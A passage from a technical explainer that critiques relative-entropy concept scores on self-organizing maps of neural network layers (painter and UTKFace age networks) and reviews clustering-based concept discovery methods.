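| Best F-measure | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Cosine distance | 0.11 | 0.55 |
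| Relative entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Giving both classes the same score seems right here, so the table counts in favour of relative entropy. But the shared score also means the two classes are not independent tests, because if the score rises for one, it will usually rise for the other.

The painter network also has only three layers to compare. Three different numbers placed in random order will be in increasing order one time in six, so a single rising sequence is weak evidence, particularly after trying four scores.

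The face network is a harder test because it has more layers. It predicts an age rather than a class, so d'Aquin used k-means to divide the ages into young, medium and old. He compared the scores at six points, from the first stage of ResNet18 to the fully connected layer he had added. Relative entropy again broadly met his requirements, but cosine distance also behaved as expected, and all four scores were more consistent across the groups than in the painter network. The face network results therefore support relative entropy but give little reason to prefer it to cosine distance.

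### Does class separation grow with depth?

The validation depends on the assumption that layers near the output represent the target classes better. A fair amount of evidence supports this for networks that classify inputs. According to *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), variation within classes shrinks relative to variation between them across the layers of trained networks. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which a measure of how mixed the classes were fell by roughly the same factor at every layer.

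The rise isn't always steady, though. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, measured class separation in fully connected networks with 15 layers. Their measure compares distances within classes to distances between classes. It is 0 for shuffled labels and −1 for perfect separation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, separation improved from the first layer. The first two layers brought no improvement on pictures of clothing, nor did the first five on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of things. In some of these early layers, the classes became more mixed. Schilling and colleagues suggest that complex data first need "preparatory" transformations.

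They also trained networks of 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that all of them followed the same curve. If so, a three-layer network would end before the rapid improvement begins. This result may not carry over from image networks to the painter network, which reads text, but it is a reason not to require every valid score to rise across three layers. A score that stayed flat or dipped in an early layer might be correct.

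Training can change the pattern too. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports that in ResNet-50, an image network, classes became easier to separate in deeper layers, as expected. In EffVit, a vision transformer, the early layers gained separability during training and then lost it.

Whether one layer represents a concept better than another also depends on the measure. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) attached probes to the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The probes reached most of the final accuracy by about the fifth layer in a 12-layer fully connected network, and by about the eighth in VGG-19, a 19-layer image network. The remaining layers mostly compressed the activations and discarded features that don't help distinguish the classes. A probe's score would be nearly flat over those layers, while a score based on how tightly examples group could keep rising. Relative entropy is computed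 from groups on a map, so the assumption probably suits it better than it would suit a probe.

A rise near the output can also come from memorisation. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The last layers took the training images from completely mixed to almost completely separated, although images with the same label had nothing in common for the network to learn. D'Aquin fills his maps with the dataset he used to build the network, including the painters it was trained on. The network did learn something general, since it also did better than chance on the painters set aside for testing, but some of the rise to 0.52 could still be memorisation. Filling the maps with only the roughly 970 test painters would show how much.

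### Why the test doesn't settle the matter for other concepts

Relative entropy may work less well for French painters than for the museum classes. The network is trained to separate the two target classes, so the difference between them may well account for most of the variation in the last layer, where a map can easily detect it. Nationality might shift the activation vectors only slightly, so the score may miss it.

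We also don't know which layer should score highest for a concept that isn't a target. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) trained probes on the layers of ResNet152, an image network. Their accuracy on 300 individual classes peaked only at the very end, after layer 151, but their accuracy at telling animals from objects stopped improving around layer 124. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) found that images in the same network formed two large groups at layer 142, one of animals and one of man-made things. By layer 148 these had broken into smaller groups, and at layer 152 there was roughly one group for each class.

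If dogs and cats move to separate cells that contain no objects in those last ten layers, the relative entropy for the concept "animals" stays high because each of those cells is still full of animals. The best F-measure drops because no cell contains a large share of all animals any more. Either result is defensible, depending on whether one cares that the layer distinguishes animals from objects or that it treats animals as one kind of thing, and the target classes don't determine which of these matters.

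Concepts unrelated to the training task may not follow this pattern. Schilling and colleagues took a ResNet50 trained on one set of image classes and measured how well it separated photographs from a different set. The separation did not improve rapidly in any of the 175 layers they counted. But when they trained a network on handwritten digits without labels, the separation of the digits improved for about 30 layers and then slowly declined. So a concept that the network was not trained to recognise can become clearer with depth, become clearer and then fainter, or hardly change.

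A concept can also score well just because it overlaps with a target class. Suppose the last layer only separates painters with work in a museum from those without, putting each group in its own cell, and the two groups are the same size. If 90% of French painters have work in a museum, their concept map is (0.9, 0.1) and the base map is (0.5, 0.5). The relative entropy is 0.37 nats, although the layer contains no information about nationality beyond what museum status implies.

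To estimate this effect, one could mix the concept maps of the two target classes in the proportions found among French painters, here 90% and 10%, and score the mixture. Only the part of the French painters' score above the mixture's score would point to something specific to French painters.

A better validation would use a concept whose location is known in advance. For example, one could insert a meaningless word into a random half of the biographies before training. The word would not help predict museums, but it would certainly be present in the embedding layer. A suitable score in that layer should be clearly above 0 for the biographies with the word and close to 0 for a random sample of the same size from all the biographies.

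### The ceiling on relative entropy

For two classes of equal size, neither can score above ln 2. Other concepts have a similar limit, which depends on s, the share of the data they cover. In the four-cell example, s is 0.1.

The concept's examples in a cell make up s × c of all the data. The cell contains those examples and perhaps others, so its base share b must be at least s × c. Rearranging this gives

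c / b ≤ 1 / s

Relative entropy is an average of ln(c / b), so it can't be more than ln(1/s). *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) proves the general version of this result for any distribution compared with a mixture that contains it. If a concept makes up a tenth of the data, it can be at most ten times as common in a cell as it is overall, which happens when it fills the cell completely. For a concept that makes up half the data, the limit is twice as common.

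| Concept's share of the data | Highest possible relative entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| 1% | 4.61 |
| 151 of 23,800 painters | 5.06 |

This affects how we should read the validation scores, because D'Aquin does not make clear whether he filled the maps with all 23,800 painters or with the balanced set of 4,832. If he used the balanced set, the top score of 0.52 is 75% of the maximum, so the last layer separates the two classes rather well. If he used all the painters, the 90% without work in a museum could not have scored above 0.11. The 0.52 must then belong to the museum painters, and it would be a modest score because their maximum would be about 2.3. Since 0.52 could be either high or modest, the range from 0.039 to 0.52 doesn't by itself support his conclusion that the score is "suitable as a measure for comparison".

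For the same reason, the raw scores of common and rare concepts aren't comparable. The concept in the four-cell example scores 0.83, while a class that covers half the data scores 0.52, yet 0.83 is only 36% of the maximum for a concept of its size. Ranking concepts by raw score therefore tends to put rare ones at the top, and chance raises the scores of small groups further.

A simple correction is to divide the relative entropy by its ceiling:

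normalised score = relative entropy / ln(1/s)

This correction is the present reference's addition to d'Aquin's method. The corrected score is 0 when the concept is distributed like the data as a whole and 1 when it shares no cell with anything else. In the example, it is 0.83 / 2.30 = 0.36. The ceiling for a single concept is the same in every layer, so the correction doesn't change which layer scores highest. It matters only when comparing different concepts, or the same concept in different datasets.

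The number of cells also limits the score. On a map with 25 equally full cells, the highest possible score is ln 25, or 3.22, for a concept that falls entirely in one cell. French painters, who are 151 of the 23,800 painters, have a ceiling of 5.06, so their normalised score on such a map could be at most 0.64, however well the layer represents them. With 225 equally full cells, the limit rises to 5.42, which is above their ceiling, so the problem disappears. Normalised scores of rare concepts are therefore too low on coarse maps, and comparisons should use the same grid size.

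Mutual information is an established alternative. It measures how much knowing a painter's cell reduces the uncertainty about whether the painter belongs to the concept. It is the average of the relative entropies of the concept and of the other examples, weighted by their shares of the data, as *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* shows. In the four-cell example, the other 900 painters have a relative entropy of 0.02, so the mutual information is 0.1 × 0.83 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10 nats. The initial uncertainty is 0.33 nats, so knowing the cell removes about 31% of it.

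This percentage is the same for "French" and "not French", whereas the normalised score in the example is 0.36 for French painters and 0.21 for the rest. Mutual information is better for measuring how well a layer's map separates members from non-members. The normalised score suits the narrower question of whether members fall in cells of their own. Neither measure corrects for chance, so a small concept still needs to be compared with random groups of the same size.

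## Reading the results for painters, gender and ethnicity

D'Aquin used relative entropy to compare concepts in his two networks, one that predicts whether a major museum shows a painter's work and one that estimates age from a photograph. He suggested that the painter network relies on rather crude facts, such as where a painter came from, and that ethnicity matters more than gender in the age network. His scores are weaker evidence for these readings than they seem, because small groups score high by chance, rare groups can score higher than common ones, and a group that differs in what the network predicts tends to stand out near the output anyway.

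### Movements, cities and museums

For the painters, d'Aquin scored every artistic movement with more than 20 painters and every DBpedia category with at least 30. He singled out these patterns:

| Concept | Where it scores high | His reading |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract impressionism | Last layer (average in the others) | Possibly connected with the museum decision |
| Abstract art | Early layers (fairly low in the last) | Distinctive vocabulary, without much effect on the prediction |
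| Painters from Florence | Last layer | A real regularity, or a bias if the regularity is false |
| Painters from Antwerp or New York City | Embedding layer | Distinctive vocabulary |

Many of the highest-scoring categories concern places or personal attributes, such as "American Women Painters" and "Jewish Painters", while categories about the work itself, such as "Landscape Artists", score lower. D'Aquin thinks this fits a small, not very accurate network trained on poor data. Such a network might well pick up crude facts that predict museum presence indirectly. In an earlier study of similar data, he and Andriy Nikolov also found signs that a network relied on a painter's country and movement.

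The vocabulary interpretation is sound if the scores are above chance, because only word choice can distinguish a group in the embedding layer's averaged vectors.

The reading for Florence is less certain. Relative entropy doesn't show which way the network classified a group, so painters from Florence would score high in the last layer whether the network put most of them among the museum painters or among the others. D'Aquin suggests the network may have learned to put most of them among the others. Counting how many painters from Florence have work in a major museum would show whether the data contain such a pattern, and counting the network's predictions for them would show whether the predictions follow it.

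DBpedia has a great many place categories of the form "painters from" somewhere, so they would fill much of any ranking. Finding many of them near the top would be more telling if they made up a larger share of the top than of the whole list.

### Women, men and five ethnic labels

D'Aquin trained the age network to predict age from the UTKFace photographs. Its ResNet18 part had already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The network's estimates were off by 6.44 years on average and accounted for 80% of the variation in age. UTKFace also labels each face by gender and ethnicity, and d'Aquin used those labels only to fill the maps.

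Both genders scored lower in the second of ResNet18's four stages than elsewhere. Women (label 1 in UTKFace's coding) scored slightly higher than men in general and clearly higher in the last layer. Among the ethnic groups, Asian (label 2) stood out in the last layer, while Black (label 1) and "Others" (label 4, which includes Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces) stood out in the first stage. Averaged over the layers, the ethnic groups scored higher than the genders.

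D'Aquin suggests that the label that stands out in the last layer could be important for the prediction, and that the two that stand out in the first stage may be easier to distinguish visually. He takes the higher average to indicate that ethnicity is "both visually and conceptually more important to the model" than gender. He adds that he can't rule out biases in the dataset, such as age distributions that differ by ethnicity.

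### The score of a random group

A group of painters drawn at random has nothing in common, so ideally it would score 0. In practice its score is above 0 because a few painters can't fill a map of 225 cells evenly.

Suppose each cell of a 15 × 15 map holds 1/225 of the data, and 30 random painters all land in different cells. Each occupied cell then has a concept share of 1/30, 7.5 times its base share, so the relative entropy is ln 7.5, or 2.01 nats. This is the lowest score any group of 30 can get on this map, because 30 painters can't be spread more evenly over the cells.

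For a group of n examples on a map of K equally full cells, the score is

relative entropy = ln(K / n) + average of ln m

Here m is the number of group members in a member's cell, including that member. The formula follows from the definition because a cell with m members has a concept share of m / n and a base share of 1 / K.

In a random group of 30, about 88% are alone in their cell, so ln m is 0 for them. Another 11% share a cell with one other member, which gives ln 2. The second term averages 0.09, which brings the expected score to 2.10 nats. In a random group of 151, the size of the French painters group, only 51% are alone. The first term is 0.40 and the second averages about 0.41, so the expected score is about 0.8 nats.

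This is a form of a known problem with estimating entropy from samples. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that an entropy calculated directly from a sample's shares is too low on average, because a sample tends to look patchier than its source. Their proof also shows that the average shortfall is the relative entropy of the sample from its source, which is exactly the chance score here. When the examples far outnumber the cells, it is about

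chance score ≈ (K − 1) / 2n

A result in *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) implies the same value for large samples.

The error can be large enough to change a published finding. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of the link between the grammatical gender of nouns and the adjectives used with them. For Italian, the link was 20.0% of its possible maximum by direct calculation and 11.4% with the estimator they recommend. The link remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages they tested.

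The next table applies the calculation to a map of 225 equally full cells. The last column is for a group that really is concentrated, with members falling at random within only one half of the map. With unlimited examples, that group would score ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

| Group size | (K − 1) / 2n | Random group | Group confined to half the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.60 | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| 30 | 3.73 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
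| 151 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

With 151 members, the confined group is easy to tell from a random one, since most random groups of that size score between 0.7 and 0.9. With 30 members, the average scores of confined and random groups are only 0.08 apart, and random groups' scores typically vary by about 0.06 in either direction, so a researcher would often miss a group that avoids half the map entirely.

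D'Aquin's minimum sizes of 20 and 30 are therefore too low for a grid this fine. A movement with 21 painters could score 2.4 nats even if the painters had nothing in common, while the French painters would need to score more than about 0.9 for the result to be interesting. Ranking groups by raw score therefore partly ranks them by size. D'Aquin noticed that the French painters' maps looked scattered and attributed this to their small number, but he did not correct the score for group size.

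Chance affects the scores of the museum classes much less. It contributes less than 0.05 nats to the score of a class of 2,416 painters, so it can't explain the highest score, 0.52, although it could account for much of the lowest, 0.039.

Real base maps are filled less evenly than the one in these calculations, which lowers the chance scores of small groups. If all the painters fell in 25 equally full cells, a random group of 30 would score 0.47 instead of 2.10. The data may occupy many cells in one layer's map and few in another's, so a random group could score 2.1 in the embedding layer and 0.5 in the last, a pattern much like that of abstract art. Uneven maps can't explain everything, since abstract impressionism stood out in the last layer. But a high score in an early layer means little until we know what a random group scores there.

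Subtracting (K − 1) / 2n fails for small groups, which need correction most. For a random group of 30 it gives 2.10 − 3.73 = −1.63, and relative entropy can't be negative. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that an entropy calculated directly from a sample is reliable only when the examples far outnumber the cells, and it cites a proof that the usual correction doesn't remove this requirement.

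*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) found the same problem in a related measure. It groups inputs that activate exactly the same neurons and estimates how much an input's group reveals about its class. In cases with more than 0.3 groups per input, the standard correction lowered the average estimate from 2.59 bits to −1.15. Three more elaborate corrections barely changed the estimate when almost every input was alone in its group. Comparing a concept with random sets of the same size requires no correction formula.

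### Why ethnic groups can outscore genders

Chance has little effect on the results for faces, because a random group the size of the smallest ethnic group, which has 1,692 photographs, would score only about 0.06 nats. Differences in group size are a bigger problem. A group's score can't exceed ln(1/s), where s is its share of the data, so the genders, which are large groups, have lower maximum scores than most of the ethnic groups, which are small.

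The ethnicity group sizes below come from *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), and the gender group sizes come from *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019). Both papers use the same photographs.

| Group | Photographs | Highest possible score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 12,391 | 0.65 |
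| Women | 11,314 | 0.74 |
| White | 10,078 | 0.86 |
| Black | 4,526 | 1.66 |
| Indian | 3,975 | 1.79 |
| Asian | 3,434 | 1.93 |
| Others | 1,692 | 2.64 |

Even if a layer separated every group perfectly, the ethnic groups would average 1.77, over two and a half times the genders' average of 0.69.

The same thing happens when the groups barely differ. Suppose a map has two cells, a group splits 60:40 between them, and everyone else splits 40:60. If the group is half the data, the base map is 50:50 and the group scores 0.020. If it is a tenth of the data, the base map is 42:58 and the group scores 0.065. The group differs from everyone else by the same amount each time, but a larger group makes up more of the base map, so it differs less from the base map and scores lower. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.029 and 0.028, which removes nearly all of the discrepancy.

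So we should expect the ethnic groups to have higher raw scores even if the network represents gender and ethnicity equally well. Ethnicity may still matter more, but d'Aquin's comparison can't show that it does. A fairer test would use mutual information for each attribute as a whole, as a percentage of the initial uncertainty (0.69 nats for gender and 1.45 for ethnicity). This would also stop the "Others", who are 7% of the photographs, from counting as much in the average as the White faces, who are 43%. Even this test wouldn't show that the network uses either attribute.

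Group size probably also explains part of the difference between women and men. When two groups make up the whole dataset and differ only slightly, the smaller one scores higher. With these numbers, women would score about 20% higher than men in every layer. That fits the slight lead d'Aquin reports in general, though perhaps not the clear lead in the last layer.

### Groups that differ in age

An age network computes its answer from the last layer before the output, so that layer must carry information about age. Research on networks that predict numbers suggests that it may carry little else. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained several such networks, including a ResNet34 (a deeper relative of ResNet18) that predicts age on UTKFace. As training went on, the vectors in that layer moved closer to a region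 with as many dimensions as the network has numbers to predict, which is a line when the network predicts only age.

The collapse can begin earlier in the network. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) measured every layer of several networks, again including a ResNet34 on UTKFace. In the layers near the output, nearly all the variation in the activations lay in as many directions as there were targets. These activations were closely aligned with the target values, and a linear formula could predict the targets from them almost as well as the whole network could.

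In a layer like this, a face's position depends mostly on the age the network assigns to it, so a group's concept map shows little more than the group's age distribution. Any group whose ages differ from everyone else's will then score above zero, even if the layer contains no other information about the group.

In UTKFace, 27% of the women are over 35, compared with 44% of the men, according to the counts in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*. If the last layer's map had just two cells, one for faces up to 35 and one for older faces, women would score 0.018 and men 0.014. These scores are small, but dividing the ages more finely can only raise them. So age could contribute to the women's higher score in the last layer. The high score for Asian faces there could have a similar cause, which d'Aquin's caveat allows for.

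It is unclear whether d'Aquin's network collapsed to this extent. Andriopoulos and colleagues found no collapse when they trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, and Rangamani and Unal also found that collapse required this penalty. D'Aquin's maps could also have missed some differences between faces, because he used cosine distance, which cannot separate vectors that differ only in length. However, the scores of his young, medium and old groups broadly rose towards the output, so the maps evidently picked up differences related to age.

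The same is true of the painter network. As d'Aquin recognises, an art movement can peak in the last layer just because it overlaps with one of the museum classes.

### A procedure for checking a score

All but the last of these checks need only the stored activations. The last also needs a second network. Each check rules out a different explanation for a high score.

1. **Compare the concept with random groups of the same size.** For a concept with 40 painters, draw 999 random sets of 40 from the same data, fill the layer's map with each set, and score it. If 12 of them score at least as high as the concept, chance would produce such a score about 1.3% of the time (13 in 1,000, counting the concept itself). This rules out the patchiness of small samples as the explanation, however uneven the base map is. The comparison has to use new scores for every layer, because the chance score changes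 with the layer's map. It also needs a stricter threshold when there are many concepts. Among 60 unrelated categories, about three would land in the top 5% by luck.

2. **Match the comparison groups on the target.** If 10 of the 40 painters have work in a museum, every comparison group should contain 10 museum painters and 30 others. For the faces, each comparison group should have the same number of people in each age band as the concept does. A concept that still scores higher than these groups does not owe its score to its mix of museum painters or its age distribution.

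It helps to repeat this with groups matched on the network's predictions instead of the true answers. If women score higher than groups matched on true age, but no higher than groups matched on predicted age, the layer seems to set women apart only because the network estimates their ages differently from those of men of the same age, a difference that matters in an audit of bias.

3. **Use examples that the network did not see in training.** This rules out memorisation. In the small fully connected networks of *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, estimates from held-out examples were within about 0.03 bits of those from the whole dataset at the deepest layer, so the effect may often be minor. The drawback is that a test set with a fifth of the data would contain only about eight members of a group of 40.

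The painter data make it possible to avoid this problem. D'Aquin balanced the classes by leaving out about 19,000 painters without work in a major museum, so the network never trained on them. If both the base map and the concept map contain only these painters, every example is new to the network and belongs to the same target class. The comparison then controls for both memorisation and true museum status, and it includes many more members of each small group than the test set does. It can't show how the network treats members of these groups who do have work in a major museum.

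4. **Repeat the measurement on several maps trained with different random seeds.** For each map, subtract the average score of the random groups from the concept's score and see whether the difference persists. This rules out an accident in the training of one map. It is no substitute for the random groups themselves, because a biased score can be very stable. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, estimates varied by 0.148 bits between networks trained with different seeds when most groups of inputs were large. When there were many small groups and the bias was much worse, they varied by only 0.025 bits. Twenty maps that all give a group of 30 about 2.1 nats would look impressively consistent and mean nothing.

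5. **Run the same analysis on an untrained network.** The second network has the same design but random weights, and each of its layers gets a new map. If painters from Antwerp stand out just as clearly there, the reason is that their biographies resemble each other, and training had nothing to do with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of test for interpretability methods in general. Its title alludes to a brain scan of a dead fish that appeared to show activity.

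A related control is a network trained on shuffled labels. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports one that classified only 15.9% of test inputs correctly. The groups into which it divided the inputs still carried 2.43 bits of information about the true classes, compared with 2.54 bits for a properly trained network that was right 99.5% of the time. Inputs of the same class were already close together, so dividing them finely enough revealed the class.

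The age network needs two comparisons, one with random weights and one with the ImageNet weights, because ResNet18 was pretrained on ImageNet before it was trained on UTKFace photographs. The second comparison would show which differences between the groups existed before the age training and which arose during it. It can extend only as far as ResNet18's pooled output, because the ImageNet version lacks the added fully connected layer.

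## Finding and naming concepts nobody labelled

The scores described so far require a labelled list, so they can only find concepts that someone thought to label. A network may also group its inputs in ways nobody anticipated. To look for these groupings, a researcher can cluster the activation vectors, see what the members of each cluster have in common, and write a description that new examples could prove wrong. Most clustering programs will return clusters from any data. It is harder to decide how many clusters to look for and to check that a description is accurate rather than just plausible.

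### How many clusters?

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. One common aid is the elbow method, which tries several numbers and looks for the point where extra clusters stop reducing the spread within clusters by much. Another is the silhouette score. It compares an example's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

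If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.75. A score near 0 means that the example lies between two clusters.

Hierarchical clustering lets researchers choose the number of clusters afterwards. The usual version starts with every vector in its own cluster and keeps merging pairs of clusters until one remains. Under Ward's rule, each step merges the pair that adds the least to the total squared distance between the examples and their cluster averages. For example, if four one-dimensional activation vectors have the values 1, 2, 6 and 8, the first merger joins 1 and 2 and adds 0.5, and the second joins 6 and 8 and adds 2. Joining the two pairs would add 30.25, so it seems sensible to stop at two clusters, though real activations rarely have such an obvious gap.

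Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, used Ward's rule to group about 210,000 words from news sentences by their BERT activation vectors. Neither the elbow method nor the silhouette score gave a reliable number of clusters, so they chose 1,000 by hand to avoid very large clusters and many tiny ones. Memory was also a constraint, because memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors. They estimate 400 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors, which suggests about 6 gigabytes for 23,800 painters.

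Three annotators then examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Some were finer than the usual linguistic categories, such as one cluster for decimal numbers in percentages and another for decimal numbers in sums of money. However, the annotators saw only real clusters, and people are good at finding connections between words. Mixing in random sets of words would have shown how often the annotators found meaning in unrelated words.

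One cluster contained words such as "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues call it "feminine roles" and take it as a sign of bias, since the sentences did not state the gender of the people in these jobs. But "people who look after a household" would fit the same words. To decide between the two names, one could check whether the cluster also contains male household words such as "Grandpa" and "butler", or words for female roles outside the household such as "actress" and "queen".

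Comparing clusters with existing labels takes less work with a program than by hand. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same label. Of their 1,000 clusters, 30% matched a part of speech, or 50% after the researchers merged the tags into nine broad types. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) applied the same 90% rule in every layer of the models it studied. It also set the number of clusters to 1,000 by hand, and found that the results weren't sensitive to this choice.

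These clusters contain words rather than whole texts. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) also clusters the vector of the marker token that a classifier uses to represent a whole sentence, so a cluster can contain words, sentences or both. If a cluster from the painter network contained thirty biographies and the word "Soviet", that word would be a hint for naming the cluster.

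The silhouette score can mislead even when it gives a clear answer. Lambert, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering for Explainability*, compared four clustering methods on ResNet-50. They grouped the network's detectors by where they responded in a single image, rather than grouping images, and fixed the number of concepts at five regardless of how many the image contained. K-means had the best silhouette score, 0.64, while a Gaussian mixture, which models each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud, scored −0.03. This doesn't show that k-means found better concepts, because the silhouette score rewards compact, well-separated clusters, and k-means is designed to produce roughly that kind of cluster.

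### Letting density decide

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, rejected k-means because nobody knows how many concepts a layer has. A neural activation pattern is a group of inputs with similar activation vectors. To find such groups, they average each detector's output over the positions in an image, then divide each neuron's activations by the largest absolute value it reaches. Without this scaling, a neuron that ranges up to 10 would outweigh one that ranges up to 1. (The scaling also magnifies a neuron that never gets beyond 0.01.)

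They then use HDBSCAN, a program that finds clusters, which are regions where the points are denser than in their surroundings. Points in sparse regions belong to no cluster. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size (five by default) instead of the number of clusters.

One pattern in a late layer of ResNet50 V2, trained on ImageNet, consisted of images of people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues checked the training photographs of tench, a species of fish, and found that almost all showed someone holding one. The network may therefore have learned to recognise the angler as much as the fish. An unlabelled search can find a concept like "people holding fish", which few people would have thought to label in advance.

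The number of patterns is a poor estimate of how many concepts a layer represents, because it still depends on the researcher's choices. In an early layer of another image network, Inception V3, averaging activations over positions split pictures with artificial white backgrounds into three patterns. Adding the standard deviation to the average put most of them in one pattern, and using only the highest activation mixed them with photographs that had bright areas. Bäuerle and colleagues found fewer patterns in early layers and generally more when they used more images. They warn that different subsets of the data can also produce different patterns.

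To name the patterns, Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine-learning practitioners to give each group of images a short title. The practitioners mostly chose similar titles, which is some evidence that the names aren't idiosyncratic. But the researchers acknowledge that people can agree on a concept that isn't what the network responds to.

### Activation atlases

An activation atlas gives an overview of a layer in pictures. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made atlases of the image network InceptionV1 as follows:

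1. Run a million images through the network and keep the activation vector from one random position in each.
2. Use UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar vectors close together, to lay out the vectors in two dimensions.
3. Draw a grid over the layout and average the vectors in each square.
4. For each average, generate an image that would produce a similar activation vector.

An activation atlas looks like a self-organizing map, but it projects the activation vectors to two dimensions before drawing the grid, whereas a self-organizing map fits its prototypes to the original vectors. Two vectors in the same square of an atlas can therefore be far apart in the original space, and their average may resemble neither.

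The number of groups equals the number of occupied grid squares. Carter and colleagues call the grid size "somewhat arbitrary" and compare it to the width of the bars in a histogram, where a bad choice can hide important features. The layout is also sensitive to UMAP's settings, and similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. Carter and colleagues also tried k-means and other clustering methods, but found the resulting pictures subjectively worse. Judging the pictures this way is reasonable when choosing a tool for browsing, but it doesn't establish that they are accurate.

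The atlases did lead to testable descriptions. When Carter and colleagues compared what supports the answers "grey whale" and "great white shark", they saw a feature that resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and mouth. So they predicted that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale would change the answer to "great white shark", and it did. They tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 images of the relevant class, and the answer changed as predicted about two times in five. With the best size and corner for the patch, this rose to about half. They also tried patches of random noise, because covering part of the animal might itself have changed the answer. They note that many comparisons between classes don't suggest a patch that works.

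### Comparing clusters with known concepts

A researcher who has labels for a few concepts can check whether the clusters correspond to them. Bíla and Farkaš did this in small networks that recognise handwritten digits (*In Search of Meaning*, 2025). For each of four visual concepts, they trained a classifier to find its concept activation region, the part of activation space where examples of the concept lie. The classifier's boundary can curve, so the region can have almost any shape. They also clustered the same activation vectors hierarchically and trained the same kind of classifier to recognise each cluster.

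The classifiers recognised clusters more accurately than concepts in every layer, and accuracy on both rose towards the output. Bíla and Farkaš point out that the first result follows partly from the definition of a cluster as a group of points that are close together. If we cut a featureless cloud of points down the middle, a classifier will recognise the two halves almost perfectly. High accuracy on clusters therefore doesn't show that the clusters are meaningful.

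Bíla and Farkaš did not fix the number of clusters, but hierarchical clustering still needs a rule for when to stop merging, and they don't give one in the paper. Clustering would mainly be useful here for comparing the locations of the clusters with those of the concepts' regions. If a concept's region contains three clusters, the network may distinguish three kinds of that concept. A cluster outside every region may represent a concept nobody labelled.

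Clusters can also look well separated in an untrained network. In *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, Paulke, Hansen and colleagues (2026) used street scenes in which people had labelled roads, cars, buildings, plants and pedestrians. They calculated a vector for each concept in each image and grouped the vectors with a Gaussian mixture. The silhouette score was 0.43 for an untrained network and 0.53, 0.54 and 0.73 for three trained ones. Some separation was likely even without training, because the labels were used to create the vectors. Without the untrained network for comparison, however, a score of 0.53 might have been credited to training. The difference was larger on the adjusted Rand index, which here measures agreement between the clusters and the labels. It was 0.27 for the untrained network and 0.60, 0.71 and 1.00 for the trained ones.

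### Turning a cell into a definition

D'Aquin and Klochko automate the naming step with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "Monet was born in Paris" and "Paris is in France". DBpedia is one. Their method takes one cell of a self-organizing map and looks for facts that distinguish the examples that match it well from those that match it badly:

1. Measure how strongly every example activates the cell, and take the 20 highest and the 20 lowest.
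2. Look up each example in the knowledge graph and collect its properties up to two links away. Two links lead from Monet to Paris to France.
3. Put the properties in a table. Drop any that are missing for more than half of the examples, turn categories into yes-or-no columns, and fill the remaining gaps with 0.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree to tell the high examples from the low ones.
5. Read the tree as an approximate definition of the cell, and its accuracy as a measure of how interpretable the cell is.

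A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the properties. A tree of depth 1 has one question, such as "Is the painter a socialist realist?". A tree of depth 3 has at most seven questions, and classifying any one painter uses at most three of them. Limiting the depth keeps the definition short.

D'Aquin and Klochko applied this to their version of the painter network, a DistilBERT model fine-tuned (trained further) on the painters' biographies. For one cell in a middle layer, the tree mainly identified painters of socialist realism, then divided the others by whether they belonged to the nineteenth century, were still alive, or had a connection with Romania. Its accuracy was 92.5%. In a later layer, a tree with 95% accuracy mainly separated Italian male painters from Spanish painters, with further splits by religion, region and period.

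Definitions like these are much more specific than a dark patch on a map, and anyone can check them against further painters. But the second tree describes a contrast between two groups, which is not quite a definition of the cell. Suppose the 20 painters closest to a cell are Italian and the 20 farthest from it are Spanish. The question "Is the painter Spanish?" separates them, but it would put every Dutch painter with the Italians. The method leaves out all the painters in between. With 23,800 painters on a map of 25 cells, the average cell is the best match for about 950, but the tree is fitted to only the 20 closest and the 20 farthest.

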